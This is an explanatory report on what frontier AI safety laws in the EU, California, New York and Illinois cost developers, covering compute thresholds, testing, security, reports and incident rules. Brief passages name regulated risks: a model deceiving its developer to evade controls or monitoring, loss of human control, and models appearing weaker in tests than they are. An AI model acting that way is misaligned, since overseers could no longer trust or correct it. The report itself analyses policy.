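# What frontier AI safety laws cost developers, 2023 to 2026

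## What a safety law can cost an AI developer

Frontier AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to assess, limit and report the risk that a model contributes to large-scale harm. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union adopted its law in 2024, California and New York followed in 2025, and Illinois did so in July 2026. The Trump administration objects that such rules burden developers and slow innovation. Supporters tend to reply that the laws require little that careful developers do not already do. Both claims are about how much a law changes what a developer spends or loses, which is hard to observe.

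### Frontier models and the thresholds in the laws

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, describes these models as large systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. Few companies can afford to build one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a training program for the 2026 generation costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and projects one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. The Washington think tank CSIS says in *Toward a Federal Framework* that only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and funding to keep building them. It lists Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that comment on nearly every draft law.

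Lawmakers need a test that picks out these models before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Most rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26, which would keep roughly 530,000 such chips busy for a week, or 10,000 for a year. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, at 10^25, a tenth of the state threshold.

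Compute is a practical first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small developers more or less automatically. But compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, fast enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and evidence such as capability tests to decide what their developers must then do. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Many developers no longer publish their training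 compute, so those counts are best read as minimums.

However, a lawmaker can learn little from a model's compute about the company that has to pay for compliance. Much of that cost is fixed. A compliance team with a budget of $2 million (an invented figure) would take 0.4 percent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 10 percent at one earning $20 million. This is the argument for a second test, based on revenue. The state laws reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York first defined that group by compute and then switched to California's revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

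Any threshold gives developers near it a reason to keep their count low. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of the stronger model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned from. They want regulators to count everything that goes into a model, except work that serves only to reduce risks to society. Without this exception, a developer could stay under the threshold by testing less.

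### The alignment tax

Before any of these laws existed, researchers used the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or capability that developers give up to build a safe AI system rather than an unsafe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* notes that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because nobody collects it and much of it is not money.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that the work cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The training pipeline took about nine months the first time and could later be run in three. Lost performance can be measured as extra computing: if the safer model always needs two attempts to match one by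 the unsafe model, the tax is 100 percent. The performance tax can also be negative. Evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT to a plain GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, because the plain model had not been trained to follow their instructions. So a developer will do some alignment work simply to have a product worth selling.

Customers can switch between AI providers easily, and Leike thought that in such a market a safety measure that reduced performance by even 10 percent might be prohibitive unless someone enforced common standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition can reduce safety spending. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals expect to finish further behind, so they cut theirs too. All of them end up in about the same positions as before, with riskier products.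 Pharmaceutical companies also gain from speed, but they avoid this pattern, probably because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety. The argument assumes that companies benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that they may not, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better.

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two broad responses to the tax, getting people to pay it and making it smaller. A safety law attempts the first. It spreads the spending across rivals only if it makes some of them do more than they would have done anyway. If every developer already meets the standard, the law leaves the race unchanged and can at most stop someone from cutting back later. A defender who insists that a law costs nobody anything is therefore also conceding,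 perhaps without meaning to, that it has not yet changed much.

### Incremental cost

The quantity that matters here is incremental cost:

incremental cost = (spending and losses under the law) − (spending and losses without it)

A hypothetical developer, A, spends $40 million a year on testing its models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and writing up its safety procedures, as its customers and board expect. A new law makes all of this work compulsory and adds filings that cost $300,000. The law requires $40.3 million of work, but its incremental cost to A is $300,000. A's rival, B, was spending $15 million on the same kinds of work. If compliance also costs B $40.3 million, B's incremental cost is $25.3 million, and A no longer has the $25 million cost disadvantage that came from spending more on safety.

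The cost of a safety law is different from the alignment tax, which is the extra cost of making a model safe. Developer A has a large alignment tax, but the law did not cause it. The law did add the cost of the filings, which is not part of the alignment tax if the filings make no model safer.

Real developers resemble A in some respects. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites others that Amazon, NAVER Cloud and G42 published in 2024 and 2025. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which mirror industry practice. But it also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangers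 such as bioterrorism or cyberattacks. Some of the other four may have tested without reporting it. If they did not, they are more like B, and an industry-wide average would hide most of a law's effect.

The "without it" half of the formula is the difficult one because nobody can observe it. Lawmaking may itself have shaped this baseline. CSIS describes company frameworks and government rules as evolving together, so a developer may have written its framework in 2024 partly because it expected a law. Other pressures also affect the baseline. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) classes the accord as self-regulation, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports a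 deadline of December 31 for hiring the auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. That requirement will add the full cost of an audit if the accord has lapsed by then, but only the cost of anything extra the state demands if a company already has an auditor under the accord.

### Five kinds of cost

The first kind of cost is paperwork and the staff who write the safety framework, prepare the reports that accompany each new model, keep records and answer regulators. These costs are the easiest to trace to a law, because developers make filings to a state office only to comply with it.

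Testing and security work costs more, and it is much harder to tell how much of that cost is due to the law. The work includes searching a model for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. A developer has commercial reasons to do most of this. For example, a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has reason to protect it from theft even if no law requires it.

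Delay costs a developer the revenue it would have earned in the meantime, and the developer may also lose its lead over rivals. A legal step delays a release only if it finishes after the other work the release requires. Three weeks of required testing cause no delay if engineers need those same three weeks to prepare the product, but they delay the release by three weeks if the product is already ready.

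A developer may also respond to a safety law by withholding a model altogether, keeping it out of one jurisdiction, or shipping it without a feature. The loss can be large, even though it doesn't appear in any budget. Askell and colleagues count both forgone products and reduced performance among the costs of responsible development, and give the example of a company that declines to build a facial recognition system.

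Legal exposure covers fines, lawsuits and the legal fees spent trying to prevent them. A company planning ahead cares about the size of a penalty multiplied by its probability. California caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. That is a small sum for any company above the law's revenue threshold. The indirect exposure may be greater, because once a developer has published a safety framework, a plaintiff can hold the company to it.

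### The measures and their dates

These costs count as compliance with a duty in force only once that duty applies, although preparation starts earlier. In the United States, only California's law was in force by December 2026. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law applies from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the state as the first to require outside audits. Its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which regards the three state laws as a de facto national standard. Because the laws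 overlap, a framework written for California will meet many of New York's requirements, and the cost assigned to each law depends on which one is counted first.

The federal government has meanwhile tried to block the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge them, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a later attempt in Congress. By December 2026, however, there were three serious federal bills that would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

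| Date | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | Dropped from the bill that contained it |
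| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | In force; cannot itself repeal a state law |
| December 19, 2025 | New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Signed; applies from January 1, 2027 |
| June 2026 | House draft to override state laws for three years | Proposed, never enacted |
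| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Signed; applies from January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| By December 4, 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in Congress | Proposed |

### What the evidence can show

No developer has to publish the difference between its costs with and without a law, so any estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. The legal texts establish what a developer must do, but not how much of it the developer was already doing. Advance estimates provide numbers, but often for the wrong kind of company. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), for example, repeats figures for the EU AI Act of up to €400,000, or 17 percent of development cost, which match only for a project of about €2.4 million. The frameworks and reports that developers publish to comply are better evidence of what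 changed, though a new document may describe existing practices. Companies know their own costs but have reasons to overstate them to legislators and understate them to investors. Enforcement records are reliable but sparse because the laws are new, and a year without fines could mean good compliance or little enforcement. Release dates are public and exact, but a model can reach Europe late for reasons unrelated to safety laws, and companies seldom explain why.

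## What the European Union requires of general-purpose models

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier developers are mainly affected by Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Every company that develops such a model and puts it on the market (a "provider" in the Act) has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act states these extra duties in four short clauses, so the better guide to cost is the Code of Practice, which has a 40-page chapter on how to meet them.

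### Which models each tier covers

The Act gives no compute figure for the lower tier. The figure in use comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidelines cover models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Ten A100 chips could perform that much computation in about a year, so the lower tier includes many companies far from the frontier. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the Commission will use them in enforcement.

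The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the upper tier by keeping its compute just under the threshold. Providers of upper-tier models must notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

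The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in its marked-up text. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption is in tension with the upper-tier duty to assess risks that stem from a model's development. In practice, a developer that plans to sell in Europe has to start safety work before release, because the Code requires a full risk assessment by then.

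### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the text in force since July 2026, lists four duties. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities if they ask. It must give companies that build on the model separate documentation explaining what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who do not want their work used. Finally, it must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

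Open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if their developers also publish the weights and information on architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the training summary, and it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission can amend the annexes that list what the documents must contain, so the cost of documentation may change without a new law.

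None of this is part of the incremental cost of safety defined earlier. The copyright duties could easily cost more than the paperwork, for example if a developer has to filter its training data again. But they protect authors and publishers, so an estimate of "AI Act compliance" that includes them overstates the cost of safety rules. The technical documentation is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), which contains the Code's transparency chapter, divides it as Annex XI does. Section 1 of the annex applies to all providers, while Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and is covered in the Code's safety chapter. The table follows the same split.

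| Duty | Providers covered | Safety cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic technical documentation (Annex XI, Section 1) | All, except for exempt open-source models | No; a general record for the authorities |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | All, except for exempt open-source models | No; serves customers |
| Copyright policy | All | No; copyright |
| Public summary of training content | All | No; mainly copyright |
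| Further documentation (Annex XI, Section 2) | Systemic risk only | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk only | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | Systemic risk only | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | Systemic risk only | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Systemic risk only | Yes, though it also protects the developer's property |

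### From the Act to the Code

The upper-tier duties in *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are worded too loosely for a finance department to budget from. Evaluations must reflect "the state of the art", cybersecurity must be "adequate", and developers must report incidents "without undue delay".

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four clauses into ten commitments. CSET, a Georgetown research center, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. If it does, some of the work of complying will also count toward other countries' rules.

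The chapter's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The Code often requires the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out a risk with a simpler method. This affects cost because even a company that already matches its most careful rivals may have to do more, and the amount of extra work will grow as the science improves.

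### The safety framework and the people behind it

A signatory first writes a safety framework like those several large developers had already published. Besides the usual capability levels and safeguards, the company must include an estimate of when its models will pass the highest risk level any of them has reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if something suggests it no longer works.

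Writing the framework takes policy staff, lawyers and safety researchers, but almost no compute. A company can start from a free sample framework that METR (2025), an organization that evaluates frontier models, has released into the public domain. Its headings closely follow the Code's chapter.

The organizational requirements may cost more. The Code presumes that a large company has allocated responsibility properly if it fills four roles:

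- a board committee or independent body that oversees systemic risk;
- executives in research or product who manage it;
- a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors it and does not run research or product;
- a head of internal audit, or someone similar, who checks that the arrangements work.

Management must also give these people enough staff, money, information and compute. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much is enough. A large listed company probably already has an audit function and a risk committee, whereas a young AI company may have to create both. Smaller firms get simpler versions of the roles, but few of them train models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

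### Identifying and measuring the risks

For each model, the developer then compiles a list of possible systemic risks, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

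The developer writes scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. This takes subject experts, such as biologists and security researchers, but little computing.

Risk analysis comes next and is the most labor-intensive part of the chapter. For each risk, the developer gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the steps that could lead to harm, and estimates the harm's likelihood and severity. The estimate can be a qualitative score such as "moderate". The tests must be reproducible and draw out the model's full ability. A model may fail a hacking task only because it lacked the right tools or was trained to refuse, so testers must give it at least the tools and techniques that a relevant attacker would have. This can mean fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) or letting it use more computing per answer. Testers must also try to break the safeguards.

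Under the Code, each evaluation team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method that the person designed, or three years of work in the field. The Code describes at least 20 business days for an evaluation as appropriate for most risks and methods. Teams also need engineers to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is, and enough compute for long tests, parallel runs and repeats.

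For a rough estimate, suppose a developer assigns five people to each of the four mandatory risks for 20 business days. The work takes 400 person-days, or four weeks if the four teams work in parallel. At an invented rate of $2,000 a day, the labor costs $800,000 per model, which is less than one percent of a training program that costs hundreds of millions. This excludes compute, which the Code gives no basis for estimating.

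Developers also test models before and after the full pre-release assessment. During development, they run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches set levels. Many of these tests can be automated. The full assessment need not repeat earlier work that still applies, which helps developers that release several related models a year.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives independent researchers free access to it. That access has to include the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company has to publish selection criteria, vet applicants and keep the less protected version secure. It pays for the computing and generally cannot hold back the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

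### The decision to release

Under the Code, developers set their own limits for acceptable risk. For each of the four mandatory risks, they must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. They then compare the test results with those levels and leave a safety margin in case, for example, the tests missed an ability or someone later defeats the safeguards.

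Once the evaluations are done, deciding whether the risk is acceptable takes little more than meetings and written reasoning. But this step could cost the developer more than any other in the chapter, because a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release, so any delay comes from the developer's own findings and the time needed to prepare the documents.

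### Safeguards and security

The Code mostly lets developers choose their safeguards, which must withstand attempts to get around them. Samwald and colleagues list examples such as removing dangerous material from training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. Data cleaning and refusal training are development costs, while a filter that checks every request uses some computing power for as long as the model is in service. That running cost grows with the number of users, and a per-model estimate of compliance costs can easily omit it.

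The security requirements are much more detailed. A developer has to protect its models at least from insiders and from a criminal group, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The measures include an inventory of every device that holds the model's weights, encrypted storage, background checks, access reviews at least every six months, and a team that responds to alerts. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

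Most of this work needs security engineers, physical controls and software, and much of the cost is fixed and can be spread across several models. Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft, so the rules could add almost nothing to one company's costs but a lot to those of a company that has grown faster than its security team.

The security requirements have two exceptions. They end when the developer publishes the weights, since the weights no longer need protection from theft. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so older closed models become exempt from this part of the Code as open models improve.

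### The model report

A developer must give the AI Office access to a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market. The developer explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report also contains all relevant test results, a description of the safeguards, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

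If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version with the main justification on time. Developers publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed if they choose, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Producing the report takes the time of the people who ran the tests, plus technical writers and lawyers. It takes hardly any compute unless the AI Office asks for more samples. Its cost, like that of other filings, is easy to attribute to the law.

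A developer also sends an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it has to finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. A company that improves its models every few weeks will therefore need staff who can quickly decide which changes require a new assessment.

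### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a developer must let qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, information, time and compute as the internal teams. The Code sets no fee, and evaluators must not depend on the developer financially. The developer needs staff to select them, arrange secure access and answer their questions. If their testing starts late, it can delay a release.

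A developer can skip this step in two ways. The first is to show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must introduce no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible increases, and have no other known feature that makes it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might pass, but a new flagship that is clearly better at hacking would not. If the model passes, the developer can also skip the free access for researchers, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of the report.

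The second way is to search for qualified evaluators and fail to find any. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because of this exception, the cost of the requirement depends partly on how many qualified evaluators exist.

### Incident deadlines

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. Samwald and colleagues give these deadlines in days rather than the business days they use elsewhere, so weekends count.

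| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days of the resolution. The developer keeps the records for at least five years.

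The main expense here is staff who monitor user complaints, news reports and incident databases, and who can investigate at short notice. Compute is a minor expense. The last row of the table could account for most of the staff's work because it includes serious harm to mental health. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may generate many such cases that someone has to examine, even if few turn out to be reportable.

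### What signing changes in law

The Act's duties bind a provider whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a provider an agreed way to show that it complies, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider gains a presumption of conformity only by following a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. The authorities then assume that the provider complies unless they can show otherwise. Providers can rely on the Code until such a standard is published.

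A company that does not sign the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The article's page on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not define "adequate." The obvious approach is to go through the Code item by item and explain how the company's own measures achieve the same result. This could save money where a company thinks a commitment is wasteful, but making the case takes legal and technical staff, and the Commission may reject it.

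The outside evaluators, 20-day testing period and separate risk executive come from the Code. Article 55 mentions none of them, and a provider could in principle comply with the Act without them. The full cost of following the Code is therefore an upper estimate of the cost of complying with the Act. The size of the overestimate depends on which cheaper alternatives the Commission would accept.

### Dates, and the effect of the Digital Omnibus

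The duties took effect in stages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released on or after August 2, 2025 had to comply immediately, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or ordering a recall, until August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Developers replace models quickly, so some older ones may leave the market before their documentation is due.

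In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It is best known for delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as certain products used in hiring or medicine, to December 2027 and August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. The August 2027 deadline for older models also stands.

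The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only Article 56(6) in Chapter V. It removes the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, justify the change on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. Articles 53 and 55 still use the earlier wording, which refers to an "approved" code, but according to the recitals, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

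The Omnibus does affect the same developers when they sell finished products. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can charge the company for the cost of supervision when it finds a violation. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot will probably use the same compliance staff for both sets of rules, which makes it harder to separate the cost of Chapter V from that of the rest of the Act.

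## What California, New York and Illinois require

The state laws are much shorter than the EU's Code of Practice and leave more decisions to developers. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law copy most of the wording of California's SB 53, but they apply only from January 1, 2027.

### Which companies and risks California covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which details the compute and revenue tests described earlier. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, and fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. The revenue test for large frontier developers counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates such as a parent company, so a small AI lab owned by a large corporation can count as large.

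Under SB 53, a smaller company above the compute threshold must still publish basic information about its models and report incidents, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which combines the thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage given earlier with a short list of causes. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

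- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition excludes a model's answer if the same information is publicly available elsewhere. Three of the four mandatory risks in the EU Code largely fit the definition. California has no counterpart to the fourth, large-scale manipulation, or to the Code's broader concerns with fundamental rights and public health. A developer that has done the Code's risk analysis will have little left to analyze for California.

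### A framework that developers write for themselves

The central duty of SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Only large frontier developers have to do this. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing whether a model has reached them;
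- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
- securing the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that all of this happens;
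- managing risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The law lists the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. It sets no capability threshold, minimum length of testing, required level of security, or level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back. The developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but does not have to hire anyone. The EU Code, by comparison, is specific about both testing time and security.

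Once the framework is public, however, the developer has to follow it, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The developer therefore sets much of its own compliance costs. For example, a company that promises that outside biologists will test every new flagship model has to pay for them at every release, while one that promises to consider outside testing where appropriate can comply for almost nothing, if such a vague sentence is enough to describe its approach.

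*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the required level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. A strict reading would raise costs most for companies with vague frameworks.

For a developer that already had a detailed framework, the main change is a loss of flexibility. Before 2026, a company that was short of time could skip a test it had promised and suffer only embarrassment. Now it has to run the test, change the framework or break the law. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework without state approval, for example to withdraw a promise that turns out to be too expensive, but if the change is material it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

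This arrangement gives lawyers a reason to go through a framework and soften any commitment the company might not meet, so part of SB 53's effect may be weaker promises rather than higher spending. Finding out how far this happened would require examining the frameworks themselves.

The legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily, and it gave inconsistent reporting as the reason for making them compulsory. This supports a low estimate of the added cost for those companies, although a legislature that wants to pass a bill has reasons to present it as modest.

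Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, and has to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi views the law more favorably, as one that leaves companies to design their own practices and lets government bodies verify the results. The enacted text supports the objection more, since it provides for no audits or routine inspections. Developers in California therefore spend little on proving that they complied.

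### Reports at each release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report lists seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. One employee could assemble this in a day from material the company needs for its customers anyway.

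Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under the framework. Writing the summaries costs little once the assessments exist. The assessments cost far more, but their number and depth depend on the framework.

Several provisions keep the cost down. A developer can put the required information in a larger document, such as the model card or system card that many companies publish with a new model. It can publish on the day of release and doesn't need a regulator's approval. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, provided it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

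For companies that update their models every few weeks, the cost of compliance may depend largely on which updates count as substantial modifications. SB 53 also leaves this to the developer's own framework, so a developer that sets a lower threshold will write more reports.

### Risks from models that stay inside the company

The duty to publish a report starts only when a developer makes a model available to others, and giving it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling access to it, and during that time the model could be writing code or running experiments with access to the company's own systems.

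To cover this gap, SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

The quarterly filing takes a few pages. The assessment could add more work, because companies that used to test models mainly before release must now also describe in their frameworks how they assess them in-house. But the law again sets no method, and the duty to file covers "any assessment" the developer makes rather than a fixed number.

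### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later.

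Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's list of reportable incidents is much shorter than the EU's. California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt, while the EU's Code covers any serious cybersecurity breach. California also has no equivalent of the Code's broad category for serious harm to health. Most developers will probably file few reports or none.

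Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. It excludes behavior that appears in a test designed to provoke it, so the developer has to detect deception in ordinary use by logging what the model does and having people or software review the logs. The law doesn't require any particular monitoring, and the reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors less carefully has less to report. The framework limits this advantage somewhat, because the developer must explain in it how it identifies incidents.

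### Whistleblowers and false statements

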